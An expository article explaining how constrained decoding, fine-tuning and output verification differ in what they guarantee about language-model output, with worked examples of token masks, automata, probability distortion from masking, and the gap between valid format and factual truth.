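# Constrained decoding, fine-tuning and verification: what each guarantees about the factual accuracy of language-model output

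## The properties of an answer and the kinds of guarantee

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by predicting, one small piece at a time, how a passage is likely to continue. People use such models to answer questions, summarise documents and turn loose text into database records. The output is nearly always fluent, but some of it is false. Developers have three main ways of making it more dependable. They can restrict what the model can emit, which is called constrained decoding. They can train the model further, on good examples or by reward, which is called fine-tuning. Or they can check the finished output, with a second program or with a score for how likely the answer is to be right. Each method guarantees something about the output, but whether it guarantees factual accuracy depends on how the text is produced.

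### How a language model produces text

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. Given the tokens so far, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, written P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ). A surrounding program picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The loop ends when the program picks a special end marker or reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it.

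Suppose the text ends with "Revenue in 2025 was $", and the model gives the token "41" a probability of 0.6 and "38" a probability of 0.1, with the rest spread thinly over other tokens. Picking the most probable token yields "41" every time, while random sampling yields "38" about one time in ten. Both numbers are estimates of how the passage would continue, given the training text and the input, rather than estimates of what the company earned.

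In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) argues that a language model completes "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong" by the same operation it uses to complete a sentence about where Frodo Baggins went after the destruction of the ring. The answer about the Moon is correct, but at this level both completions are likely sequences of words. The model has "no access to any external reality against which its words might be measured". On Shanahan's account, fine-tuning does not change this. It skews the distribution towards continuations that human raters approve of, but the model still produces a distribution over tokens.

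It does not follow that the probabilities carry no information about the world. Much of what people write is true, and a model of their writing absorbs a good deal of it. Shanahan grants that a model encodes knowledge in the sense in which an encyclopedia does, and in a later note, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), disowns the reading that such systems are "just" next-token predictors. The difficulty shows where the training text offers no pattern to learn. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to reply only if it knew. Three attempts produced three different dates, all wrong. A date is a likely continuation of a question about a birthday, and the loop supplies one whether or not the right one is available. (Later training could discourage this, but the usual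 ways of grading models reward a guess over an admission of ignorance.)

### Where the methods act

Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), a test of commercial legal research tools, compares this to an open-book examination. A model that would otherwise have to produce the year of an obscure court decision from what it learned in training now has the year in its input. The comparison is fair, but no step checks whether the retrieved passage is true, and nothing forces the model to follow it. The passage's tokens only make continuations that agree with it more likely, though often much more likely. Magesh and colleagues point out that where a special legal rule conflicts with a more general one,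 the output may follow the general rule because the training data contained more text about it.

The three families of methods act at different stages. Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, and therefore all its probabilities, before any question arrives. During generation, constrained decoding sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero after the model calculates the probabilities and before a token is chosen. Verifiers and confidence scores usually assess finished text, which the system can then release, correct or withhold. Retrieval can be combined with any of these methods.

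### A revenue figure and five properties

In an invented example, an analyst asks an assistant for a company's revenue in 2025. The assistant searches a store of company filings, finds the annual report and returns a short record with a number, $41.2 million, and a reference, page 12. Page 12 does give that number. The company has since published a corrected figure of $38.7 million, but nobody has added it to the store.

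The answer has *structure* if it conforms to a formal format. Here the format is a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields, types and permitted values that the record must have. A program can check conformity without any notion of what revenue is, so a record that passes can still contain false values. Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, describe a record in JSON, a common text format for data, that lists a person's occupations as "American country music artist" and "composer" where the source supports only "country music artist" and "composer". Every validator accepts it. They tested 21 models on extracting values from supplied text, and the model with the best overall result, GPT-5.4, scored 99.3% on valid records, 79.8% on exact values and 46.9% on records correct throughout. Part of the gap is due to wording, because the scoring is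 strict ("United States" counts as wrong where the reference has "American"). A softer measure that gives credit for overlapping words puts the same model at 86.9%, still well below its score for valid records. *The Constraint Tax* (2026), a study of small language models, recommends that developers count the outputs that are valid but wrong, since parsers don't catch them.

*Style* is the manner of an answer: its tone, its hedging, and whether it looks like a sourced text. Kalai and colleagues observe that bluffs tend to be specific, such as "September 30" rather than "sometime in autumn". A page number has a similar effect on a reader. A reference to page 12 is a feature of style until someone checks the page, because it would look the same if the report had no page 12.

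An answer has *traceability* if each citation leads to a source, or a passage in one, that exists. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, collected 53,090 web addresses cited by ten models and research agents, most of them from 2025. Depending on the system, between 5% and 18% of the addresses failed to open. Between 3% and 13% were also missing from the Wayback Machine web archive, and so had probably never existed. The archive has gaps, so a real page that it never captured would be wrongly counted as invented. Dead links to real pages have different causes and remedies from invented addresses. For OpenAI's research agent, about two thirds of the broken addresses had once led to real pages.

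A claim is a single statement that is true or false on its own. It has *support* if it appears in the cited passage or follows from it. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) give a test for this in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. A claim s, read as of a given time, is attributable to a passage P if an ordinary listener would, with a chosen level of confidence, agree to the sentence "According to P, s". The claim has to be complete before the test applies, so "He was 25 years old" must first be expanded to "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released". A passage that gives only his date of birth and the album's release date supports the full claim, because the listener can do the subtraction.

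Support fails far more often than traceability. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write cited research reports, then fetched the cited pages. For the frontier models of early 2026, over 94% of the links worked and over 80% of the pages dealt with the right topic, but only 39% to 77% supported the claim. Some of these failures may come from the method, which applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it and counts doubtful cases as failures. Onweller and colleagues call the last measure factual accuracy, but it measures support, because the evaluator, itself a language model, compared each claim only with the cited page.

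*Truth* is agreement with the world, whatever the source says. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately exclude it from their test, which takes the source as a reference and leaves the source's quality to a separate check. A legal example shows why that check is needed. Lexis+ AI, one of the tools that Magesh and colleagues tested, answered a question about abortion law with the "undue burden" standard from *Casey*. *Casey* is a real decision that set that standard, but the Supreme Court overruled it in 2022.

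The revenue answer has the same fault. Truth is the only property it lacks, since it is well formed, reads well, and cites a real page that contains the figure. The table shows that small changes to the answer can leave it with some of the other properties but not the rest, although every version could have the same confident style.

| Answer | Structure | Traceability | Support | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
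| Valid record: $41.2 million, page 12 of the stored filing | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Valid record: $14.2 million, page 12 of the stored filing | yes | yes | no | no |
| Valid record: $38.7 million, page 12 of the stored filing | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Valid record: $41.2 million, a page that does not exist | yes | no | no | no |
| Plain sentence instead of a record: $38.7 million, citing the published correction | no | yes | yes | yes |

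A checker that compares answers with the stored filing would accept the false $41.2 million and reject the true $38.7 million. There is no standard way to fix this. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no accepted formalism for specifying which version of the data a claim must match to count as true. They also found that automated systems largely lack a way to correct verdicts already published, which professional fact-checkers do by hand.

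### What "hallucination" means

Much of the literature uses one word, hallucination, for both failures of support and failures of truth. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the confusion to the history of the term. Researchers in machine translation first used it for translations unrelated to the source text. In summarisation, it came to mean anything in a summary that the document did not support, even if it was true. As models began to answer questions without a source document, researchers extended the word to false statements in general.

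An older distinction from summarisation research, still in use, separates *intrinsic* hallucinations, which contradict the source, from *extrinsic* ones, which add something the source neither confirms nor refutes. An extrinsic hallucination can be correct. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) gives the example of a model that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797, a detail that is missing from the reference text but may well be accurate.

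Researchers still disagree about what counts as a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues use the term for plausible falsehoods. Magesh and colleagues apply it to an answer that contains incorrect information or wrongly asserts that a source supports a statement. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, propose defining it only as output that is inconsistent with the training data or the input, whether or not the output is true. By their definition, a model trained on data up to September 2023 does not hallucinate if it names Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics, although that answer has been false since the Paris games of 2024. If the user supplies a document that places the 2024 games on Mars, the true answer "Paris" is a hallucination because it contradicts the document.

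Liu and colleagues propose to make the disagreement explicit. They argue that every use of the word "hallucination" presupposes a reference world W (a document, a database, the record of real events) and a policy P for deciding which source prevails in a conflict. Given an input x, each claim c in the output then has a value T(x, c), which is true, false or unknown, and the output contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false. In the revenue example, $41.2 million is correct if the stored filing is the sole authority, but a hallucination if the company's latest published figure prevails. Readers therefore need to know the reference to interpret a report that a technique cuts hallucinations by 40%.

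Vendors have benefited from the ambiguity of "hallucination". LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", which may have been accurate if it meant that the linked cases exist. Magesh and colleagues used a broader definition and found that the legal tools they tested in 2024 hallucinated in 17% to 33% of answers. "Unsupported" and "false" are better terms than "hallucinated" when the difference between them matters.

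### Three kinds of assurance

Methods also differ in how firmly they secure a property. The firmest assurance is a *guarantee by construction*, which holds for every completed output because the system cannot produce a violation. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) gives an example. A model trained to follow complicated schemas matched them in 93% of cases on OpenAI's benchmark, and constrained decoding raised the figure to 100%. The guarantee comes from the decoding method rather than the score, since a benchmark can miss a rare failure. If the program removes, at every step, each token that would break the format, no finished output can break it. This requires the software to translate the schema correctly and the output to finish. OpenAI lists the exceptions, including refusals of unsafe requests and answers cut off at the length limit, and warns that the values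 inside a valid record may still be wrong.

A *statistical guarantee* is a proved limit on how often errors occur across many cases. The main example is conformal prediction, a technique that uses cases with known answers to set a threshold for what the system may release. Kekatos and colleagues give its form as Pr[L ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − α: the error L in an output stays within a tolerated size ε with probability at least 1 − α. With α at 0.05, about 50 of 1,000 revenue answers may exceed the tolerated error, and nothing in the guarantee indicates which. What it needs is a sample of cases with reliable labels and grounds for believing that those cases and the later ones are exchangeable, meaning that their order makes no difference to the probabilities. A threshold set on the filings of large, old companies loses its warrant when the questions turn to start-ups. (Formal verification, which proves a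 property for every case that meets stated conditions, is a different undertaking.)

Most of what fine-tuning achieves is a *trained tendency*, meaning behaviour that training makes more frequent, with no proved limit on exceptions. The 93% in OpenAI's test is a tendency. The evidence for a tendency is a measured frequency, which is reliable only to the extent that the test resembles actual use. Training alone does not guarantee truth because language models commonly give every possible string some positive probability, and *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) notes that such a model will also produce falsehoods with positive probability. That probability might be tiny, however, and for many purposes a strong tendency towards truth is more useful than a perfect guarantee of format.

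The kind of guarantee that is possible depends on the property. A program can enforce structure at every step because it needs only the schema and the text so far. It can do the same for traceability if it has a complete list of the sources. To enforce the truth of the revenue figure, it would need the correction, which is not in the store. A statistical guarantee can cover truth, but only if the people who label the sample use the corrected figures. If they label from the stored filings, the proved limit applies to disagreement with the filings, and $41.2 million counts as correct.

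## How constrained decoding enforces a format

Constrained decoding requires knowing, at every step, which tokens could still lead to a valid record. Most earlier programs that blocked invalid tokens tested the entire vocabulary at every step, about 50,000 tokens for GPT-2. In *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models*, Willard and Louf (2023) moved that work to a single pass before generation begins.

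### From a schema to a mask

The software first translates the schema into a finite automaton or, for more complicated schemas, a grammar. A finite automaton has a finite set of states Q, an alphabet of characters Σ, a function δ that gives the next state for each state and character, a starting state q₀, and a set of accepting states F. The automaton reads a text one character at a time and accepts the text if the last character leaves it in a state in F.

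*Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) calls a state *live* if some path leads from it to an accepting state, and *dead* if none does. Once a text has put the automaton in a dead state, no continuation can make the text fit the format.

A token often contains several characters, so before generation the software runs every token w from every state q and records the resulting state, T(q, w). This table shows which tokens lead from each state to a live one. During generation, the software only looks up the tokens allowed in the current state, which on average takes the same time regardless of vocabulary size.

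At each step the model computes a probability P(t) for every token t, as it would without constraints. The program then applies a *mask* m, which is 1 for allowed tokens and 0 for all others, and rescales what is left so that the probabilities again add up to one:

P′(t) = m(t)·P(t) / Σᵤ m(u)·P(u)

The decoder picks a token from P′, moves the automaton to the next state listed in the table, and repeats. It can pick the end-of-output token only when the automaton is in an accepting state.

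### A year field, worked by hand

Suppose a schema requires a record with one field, the year, whose value is a four-digit string beginning with 20. A valid output is `{"year":"2025"}`. To keep the automaton small, the format permits no spaces and the model's vocabulary has only nine tokens: `{"year":"`, `0`, `2`, `5`, `20`, `25`, `fiscal`, `"}` and the end marker.

| Text so far | Allowed tokens |
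|---|---|
| (nothing) | `{"year":"` |
| `{"year":"` | `2`, `20` |
| `{"year":"20` | `0`, `2`, `5`, `20`, `25` |
| `{"year":"2025` | `"}` |
| `{"year":"2025"}` | end marker |

Only one token can begin a valid record, so the opening is forced. Suppose the model then gives `fiscal` a probability of 0.40, `20` 0.30, `25` 0.15, `2` 0.10, and all other tokens a total of 0.05. Without a mask, `fiscal` is the most likely continuation, perhaps as the start of "fiscal 2025", which a database would reject even though a person would understand it. The mask removes `fiscal`, and it also removes `25` because no year starting with 25 fits the pattern. The two allowed tokens, `20` and `2`, had a combined probability of 0.40, so after rescaling `20` has 0.30/0.40 = 0.75 and `2` has 0.25.

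Suppose the program picks `20`. The model then gives `25` a probability of 0.72 and the other four allowed tokens a total of 0.08, so rescaling raises `25` to 0.90. If the program picks `25`, the only allowed next token is `"}`, which gets a probability of 1 even if the model gave it 0.01. The end marker is then the only allowed token, so it also gets a probability of 1. The mask would also have allowed 2020 or 2005, and 2025 was more likely only because of the model's probabilities.

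### Why every finished output is valid

The proof takes a few lines. Write Φ(ω) for "the text ω is a valid record". Nagy, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ChopChop*, call a text ω *completable* if some continuation makes it valid:

completable(ω, Φ) = ∃ω′ such that Φ(ωω′)

The empty text is completable if the schema has at least one valid record. The mask allows a token only if the text remains completable after adding it, so the text is completable at every step. The mask allows the end marker only when the text is already valid. Any output that ends is therefore valid, however bad the model's probabilities are.

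The argument depends on the mask being exact. If the mask is too permissive, generation can reach a dead end. A final check of the whole text will still block invalid outputs, as Nagy and colleagues point out, but the program then has to back up or start again. A mask that is too strict preserves validity but excludes some valid outputs, possibly including the correct one.

Every step must also have at least one allowed token. If the token `0` were removed from the example's vocabulary, the loop could get stuck after `2`. The automaton would be in a live state, because the character 0 would continue the year, but no token would begin with 0. Nagy and colleagues therefore require a vocabulary that can spell any string.

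Finally, the proof does not guarantee that generation will reach the end of the output. If the format allows a number of any length, the model can keep adding digits. *Structured Outputs*, OpenAI's current documentation, describes a real case. In an older feature that enforces valid JSON but no particular schema, a model that isn't instructed to write JSON may produce whitespace until it reaches the token limit. The constraint doesn't prevent this because each space is allowed where it occurs.

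### What a constraint can express

The simplest constraints are regular expressions, compact patterns such as `20[0-9]{2}` for the years above. A finite automaton can enforce any of them. They suit dates, codes and flat records, but they can also encode the rules for requests to a web service. In *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*, Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026) generated regular expressions from the published specifications of services such as Slack and Google Calendar, then used them to constrain models writing requests to those services. Illegal addresses and arguments fell to zero. On 395 synthetic tasks, the rate of correct requests rose by an average of 209% or 143%, depending on how much of the request the prompt already contained. The starting rates were low, and a legal request can still be the wrong one for the task.

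A finite automaton has a fixed number of states, so it cannot keep count of brackets nested to an arbitrary depth. A context-free grammar can describe such nesting because its rules may refer to themselves. The corresponding machine, a pushdown automaton, adds a stack. It puts each opening bracket on the stack and removes it when the matching bracket closes. Willard and Louf extended their index to pushdown automata to cover JSON and programming languages. OpenAI converts every schema into a context-free grammar for the same reason, and gives the example of a schema for a web page whose elements may contain elements of the same kind, to any depth.

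Grammars of this sort cannot enforce rules that connect distant parts of a text, such as the rule that a program must declare a variable before using it. Even simple data formats have such rules. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which the model Qwen-2.5-32B was constrained by a complete grammar for TOML, a configuration file format. Of 1,000 documents, 66 defined conflicting keys, an error the grammar cannot detect.

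*ChopChop* is a tool for enforcing rules like these. It builds a finite description of all the programs that could complete the text so far, removes those that break the rule, and checks whether any are left. In one example, the model has to write a sum of odd numbers with an even total. After `1+2`, the tool rejects `+` because that would end the second number at 2, which is even. It accepts another `2` because `1+22` can still become `1+221`.

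Nagy and colleagues tested the tool on three small code models at five levels of randomness. One task was to rewrite a program as an equivalent one. When the prompt asked the models to mark off their code from any commentary, 124 of 150 attempts succeeded with the semantic constraint, compared with 39 with a grammar alone and 26 with no constraint. The grammar was so permissive that when one model wrote an English sentence beginning "Here is an equivalent refactored version of the program", the parser accepted it as a series of function calls. The semantic constraint rules out that sentence because its words are undefined variables.

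Semantic constraints also have limits. No procedure can decide in general whether two programs are equivalent, so *ChopChop* accepts only those that a fixed list of rewriting rules can prove equal. For type errors, such as using text where a number belongs, an exact check on unfinished programs is impossible. The tool therefore lets through some that cannot be completed correctly, to avoid blocking others that can. A newer system, *AGDECODE* (Maghera, Arya and colleagues, 2026), aims to prevent crashes in C programs, such as those caused by dividing by a variable that might be zero. It uses automatic theorem-proving software, which sometimes returns no verdict. The system can then reject the token, at the risk of blocking a safe program, or continue and resolve the question later. All the properties in this work concern how the parts of a program fit together, so checking them does not show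 whether a factual claim, such as a figure for a company's revenue, is correct.

### Exceptions in commercial products

In 2026, developers who run their own models can choose among open-source engines such as Outlines (Willard and Louf's library), XGrammar, LLGuidance, SynCode and the grammar feature of llama.cpp. Those who use a commercial model depend on the provider's implementation of constrained decoding, and its documentation describes the limits of the guarantee.

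Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, the documentation for the company's Claude models, says that output will match the schema "in most cases". If the model refuses a request for safety reasons, the refusal takes precedence over the schema. If the output reaches the token limit, it may stop partway through a record. A code in the response identifies either event, so a developer's program can detect it.

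Capitalisation is a more awkward exception because the response completes normally, with no warning. When a schema lists the permitted values of a field, the output may capitalise a value differently. In the documentation's example, the schema permits "Conversation topic 3" and the response contains "Conversation Topic 3". An exact comparison of the two strings will fail, and Anthropic advises developers to ignore case.

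The mask does not enforce every rule in a developer's schema. Anthropic's service does not support minimum and maximum values for numbers, limits on the length of strings, or recursive schemas, and it returns an error if a request contains them. Most of the company's programming libraries work around this by removing a rule such as "at least 100" from the schema, adding it to the written description of the field, and in many cases checking the response afterwards. The developer's code looks the same, but constrained decoding does not guarantee the limit, which becomes an instruction that the model usually follows.

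A developer also cannot combine a schema with Anthropic's citation feature, which inserts references to the source documents into the text of an answer. Requesting both returns an error. In the revenue example, the page number would have to be an ordinary field of the record, where the mask would accept any whole number.

The code examples in OpenAI's current documentation handle refusals, truncation and a content filter that stops generation partway. OpenAI's service supports recursive schemas and minimum and maximum values, although the numerical limits are unavailable for fine-tuned models. Where they are available, constrained decoding guarantees that the output respects a limit such as "revenue between 0 and 500", whereas with the other provider the limit is only an instruction to the model. OpenAI also requires every field to be present, so a value that may be missing needs an explicit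 null option.

### Constraints that forbid correct outputs

A constraint is *incomplete* if it rejects some correct outputs. If the revenue schema called for a whole number of millions, the model could not write the true figure of 38.7, and every valid record would be at best rounded. A developer can make this mistake in the schema, or the decoding software may support only part of the target language.

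Biagiola and colleagues studied the second case with an existing decoder that blocks type errors in TypeScript code. They ran six models on standard programming problems and counted the programs that passed all the tests. The models did better without the decoder in nearly every configuration. At the lowest randomness setting, Qwen-2.5-32B solved 82.3% of one problem set without the decoder and 72.3% with it.

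In one failure, the model was writing a function that counts palindromes and began to call a helper, `isPalindrome`, which it would normally have defined further down. TypeScript permits calling a function before defining it, but the decoder does not support this, so it blocked the name partway through. The model had already written "is", and it continued with `isNaN`, a built-in test for values that are not numbers. The resulting program compiles but gives wrong answers. In other cases the model repeated itself until time ran out. The decoder would have rejected 982 of the 4,231 compiling programs that the smallest model, Gemma-2-2B, wrote without constraints.

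Biagiola and colleagues measured the largest loss when they removed the optional space before the equals sign from their complete TOML grammar, so that `foo=1` remained legal and `foo =1` did not. The reduced grammar can still express every document, but the share of documents that exactly matched the reference fell from 62.5% to 1.9% for Qwen-3-Coder-Next-80B. Models usually write that space, and blocking it pushed this model into sequences it would otherwise hardly ever produce.

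About 97% of the outputs in the failing condition ran out of time or tokens, so the model mostly failed to finish a document, which a developer would notice at once, rather than producing a false one. The effect varied widely between models, with the same change lowering Gemma-2-2B from 48.1% to 28.6% but Qwen-2.5-32B only from 41.3% to 39.7%. Forbidding comments did not reduce performance for any of the three models.

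The complete grammar helped the weakest model, Gemma-2-2B, considerably, raising its exact matches from 31.3% to 48.1%. The 80-billion-parameter model scored 62.5% with or without the grammar because it already made almost no syntax errors. The practical lesson is to test a constraint against known correct outputs before using it. Training the model to suit the constraint also helps, but only partly. After training, Qwen-2.5-32B solved 77.6% of the TypeScript problems with the decoder, still fewer than the 82.0% it solved without it.

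The results for *ChopChop* fit this account. Its grammar covers only a fragment of TypeScript, and with that grammar alone, 651 of the models' 1,080 attempts compiled, compared with 781 with no constraint. Adding the type rules raised the number to 932. The decoder that Biagiola and colleagues examined reached 1,035 because it covers more of the language. The same decoder lowered the share of programs that passed their tests, so a constraint can make more programs compile while reducing the number that work. Even a complete constraint changes the relative probabilities of the valid answers, which may change the content of the output.

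### Three revenue figures that pass

Willard and Louf give a small example of how an answer can fit the required format and still be wrong. They asked a version of GPT-2, a weak model by later standards, what year Noam Chomsky was born. Without constraints, it wrote a rambling passage that put the birth in "about 1895" near Paris. With a pattern that allowed only four digits beginning with 19, it answered 1952, although the pattern also allowed the correct year, 1928.

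The revenue record works the same way. Suppose its schema requires a year, a revenue in millions of dollars and a page number, with revenue declared as a number. In simplified form, the part of the automaton that reads the revenue has one state for digits before the decimal point, one for the point and one for digits after it. A number may end in either digit state.

| Revenue | States visited | Result |
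|---|---|---|
| 41.2 (the stored filing) | digit, digit, point, decimal | accepted |
| 38.7 (the published correction) | digit, digit, point, decimal | accepted |
| 999 (an invented figure) | digit, digit, digit | accepted |

The false 41.2 and the true 38.7 take the automaton through the same states, so no mask computed from those states can distinguish them. If the provider supports upper limits, a limit of 500 would exclude 999 but still allow both 41.2 and 38.7.

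## What format constraints do to the accuracy of the content

A mask that allows both 41.2 and 38.7 can still change how likely each figure is, because it moves probability from forbidden outputs to permitted ones. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) derive the size of the change in *Constrained Decoding*.

### How a mask changes the probability of an answer

Write P(y) for the probability of a complete answer y without constraints, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. At step t, let Zₜ be the total probability that the model gives to the allowed tokens. Rescaling divides the probability of each allowed token by Zₜ. A valid answer consists entirely of allowed tokens, so over an answer of T tokens the divisions multiply:

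P_C(y) = P(y) / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Z_T)

An invalid answer contains at least one forbidden token, so its probability is 0. No Zₜ can exceed 1, so every valid answer y is at least as likely under the constraint, P_C(y), as without it, P(y). This holds whether y is true or false, so the constraint can also make false answers more likely.

Suppose a form asks for the year a company was founded. The correct year is 1956, the form accepts only a year, and each possible answer is a single token.

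| Answer | Without the mask | With the mask |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 (correct) | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 1965 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| "I don't know" | 0.50 | 0 |

Here Z is 0.50, so the mask doubles the probabilities of both the right and the wrong year. Over 100 such questions, the model without a mask would answer with a year about 50 times and be right in 30 of them. With the mask it would give a year all 100 times and be right in 60. Accuracy among the years given is 60% in both cases. On a test that counts only correct answers, the mask would double the score from 30 to 60, but in a database it would also raise the number of false dates from 20 to 40.

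### Masking is not the same as conditioning

The probabilities of both years double because the mask acts only once. When it acts over several steps, the probabilities of different valid answers can rise by different factors. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with strings of five binary digits. Every string that starts with 1 is valid, but the only valid string that starts with 0 is 00000, so 17 of the 32 possible strings are valid. The model in the example gives each of the 32 strings a probability of 1/32.

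Conditioning on validity means dropping the invalid complete outputs and rescaling the probabilities of the rest by a single factor, which would give each valid string a probability of 1/17. Masking instead gives 00000 a probability of 1/2. Both digits can begin a valid string, so the program still writes 0 first half the time, and after that the mask allows only zeros. In the formula, Z₁ is 1 and the other four factors are 1/2 each, so masking divides the string's original probability of 1/32 by 1/16. The mask forbids no tokens at any step of a string such as 10110, so its probability stays at 1/32.

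The mask checks whether a valid ending exists, but not how likely the model was to write it. This can affect facts as well as bit strings. Suppose a record must name the city of a company's head office, and the schema permits only "Boston" and "New York". The model gives "Boston" a probability of 0.40, "New Haven" 0.55 and "New York" 0.05. Boston is eight times as likely as New York, so conditioning on the two permitted answers would give Boston 0.89. With a mask, however, the program writes "New" with probability 0.60 and must then continue with "York", so New York rises from 0.05 to 0.60 while Boston stays at 0.40. A program that always picks the most probable token would answer New York every time.

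If Boston is correct, the formula's guarantee holds, since Boston has not become less likely. But the share of valid answers that are correct has fallen from 89% to 40%. The model that wrote `isNaN` in place of `isPalindrome` made a similar error, but in that case the decoder wrongly blocked `isPalindrome`, whereas the schema here has no mistake in it.

*Attention Meets Reachability* (Alpay and Senturk, 2026) proves that masking and conditioning differ in general. In its example, a format with only two valid strings, masking gives one string a probability of 0.4, while conditioning gives it about 0.06. The paper also shows that the distortion at each step depends on how much the allowed tokens differ in their chances of leading to a valid ending. The distortion is therefore small when the model would almost always finish correctly anyway. This is a good reason to describe the schema in the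 prompt as well as enforcing it. Anthropic's service adds such a description automatically.

### Restoring the model's own probabilities

The simplest way to condition on validity is to generate without a mask and discard invalid outputs until a valid one appears. This gives the right distribution but can take many attempts. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025), an 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote test scripts for the database SQLite, and only 2 of 500 unconstrained outputs fitted the grammar.

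Park and colleagues proposed *grammar-aligned decoding* in 2024. For any unfinished text w, let c(w) be the probability that the model, continuing freely from w, would produce a valid output. Multiplying each token's probability by c of the resulting text, and then rescaling, gives exactly the conditional distribution. In the head-office example, c("New") is 1/12 and c("Boston") is 1, which gives the correct weights of 0.05 and 0.40.

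In practice, c takes too long to compute because it sums over every possible continuation. Park's algorithm, ASAp, starts with estimates that are too high and lowers them whenever a sample is invalid. It eventually reaches the right distribution. Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues explain in *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) that ASAp works well if a few errors account for most of the invalid probability, but it has to discover each error separately, and the number of possible errors can grow exponentially with the length of the text. In the SQLite task, 100 samples from ASAp were further from the target than samples from ordinary masking.

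Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues use Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that reach a distribution by repeatedly revising a sample. Their program first generates a valid output w with a mask. It then keeps a randomly chosen part of the beginning (possibly nothing), generates the rest again under the mask, and obtains a second valid output w′. It replaces w with w′ with probability

α = min{1, [P(w′) · q(w | w′)] / [P(w) · q(w′ | w)]}

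where q(w′ | w) is the probability of proposing w′ when the current output is w. The rule favours outputs that the model considers likely, and corrects for those that the mask proposes too often. The program never needs the total probability of all valid outputs, because that total cancels out of the fraction.

If we apply the rule to the five-bit strings and every revision starts from scratch, a proposed move from 00000 to a string that starts with 1 always succeeds, while a proposed move in the other direction succeeds one time in sixteen. The probability of 00000 starts at 1/2, falls to about 0.27 after one revision and 0.07 after five, and approaches 1/17, or about 0.06, with more revisions.

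On 36 benchmark problems, ten such revisions brought the samples closer to the model's conditional distribution than masking did. The distance, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, fell by a factor of 2 to 5, depending on the variant. Princis and colleagues (2025) note in *TreeCoder* that a third technique, sequential Monte Carlo, also converges to this distribution. It needs more memory because it develops many partial outputs in parallel.

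Özgü and colleagues report that ASAp's repeated sampling can make it 20 times slower than masking, and they propose to learn the correction in advance. They generate 1,000 unconstrained outputs for each grammar, record which are valid, and train a small model to estimate c from the parser's current state and the next token. In their tests, this cut the divergence to between a fifth and a quarter of that of plain masking and added at most 25% to the running time. The method keeps the mask, so the output is still guaranteed to be valid.

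These methods can remove errors that the mask introduces, such as the false New York, but not errors in the model's own probabilities. In the founding-year example, masking and conditioning give the same result, and 1965 keeps its probability of 0.40. The experiments measure how closely the output matches the model's distribution and, in one case, how much of a program's code the generated inputs exercised. None measures whether a factual statement is true.

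### The dispute over reasoning

Models often answer hard questions better if they first write out their reasoning. In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) argued that strict formats interfere with this reasoning. They compared enforcing JSON, instructing the model to use a format, and having the model answer in ordinary language and then convert the answer. The last method did about as well as unrestricted text. The stricter formats lowered accuracy on reasoning tasks, though they could help with classification. For example, Gemini 1.5 Flash did much better at a medical diagnosis task in JSON mode, perhaps because the format limited it to the permitted labels.

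Schall and de Melo (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, tested 11 models and found that constraints often helped those that had not been trained to follow instructions. Instruction-tuned models often did worse on text-generation tasks, though their performance on classification stayed steady. The constraints pushed these models away from their usual phrasing and into sequences they assigned lower probability.

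Nguyen and colleagues dispute that the mask is to blame. They attribute most of the losses to comparisons in which the prompt and the output format differed as well as the decoding, and they offer a proof that masking alone does no harm. The proof is the formula above, applied to the correct answer. It rests on several assumptions:

- The prompt, the expected format and the reasoning that precedes the answer are the same with and without the mask.
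- The correct answer satisfies the constraint.
- At every step, the model gives some allowed token a probability above zero.
- An answer counts as correct only if it is in the required format.

If the mask also removes some probability along the path to the correct answer, that answer becomes strictly more likely.

Whether the mask improves accuracy can depend on the last assumption. Suppose that in the founding-year example the 0.50 had belonged to "founded in 1956" instead of "I don't know". A person would find the right year in 80% of the unconstrained answers but only 60% of the masked ones, because the mask redistributes the removed probability regardless of what the removed text meant. In the proof, this is still a gain from 30% to 60%, because a program that expects a bare year could not have read the longer answer.

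Because of the first assumption, the proof applies only when the constraint covers the answer alone. If the constraint also covers the reasoning, it may exclude good arguments, bad ones or both, and Nguyen and colleagues say that the effect cannot be determined in general. The formula therefore cannot rule out the harm that Tam and colleagues suspected, that the format spoils the reasoning before the model reaches an answer.

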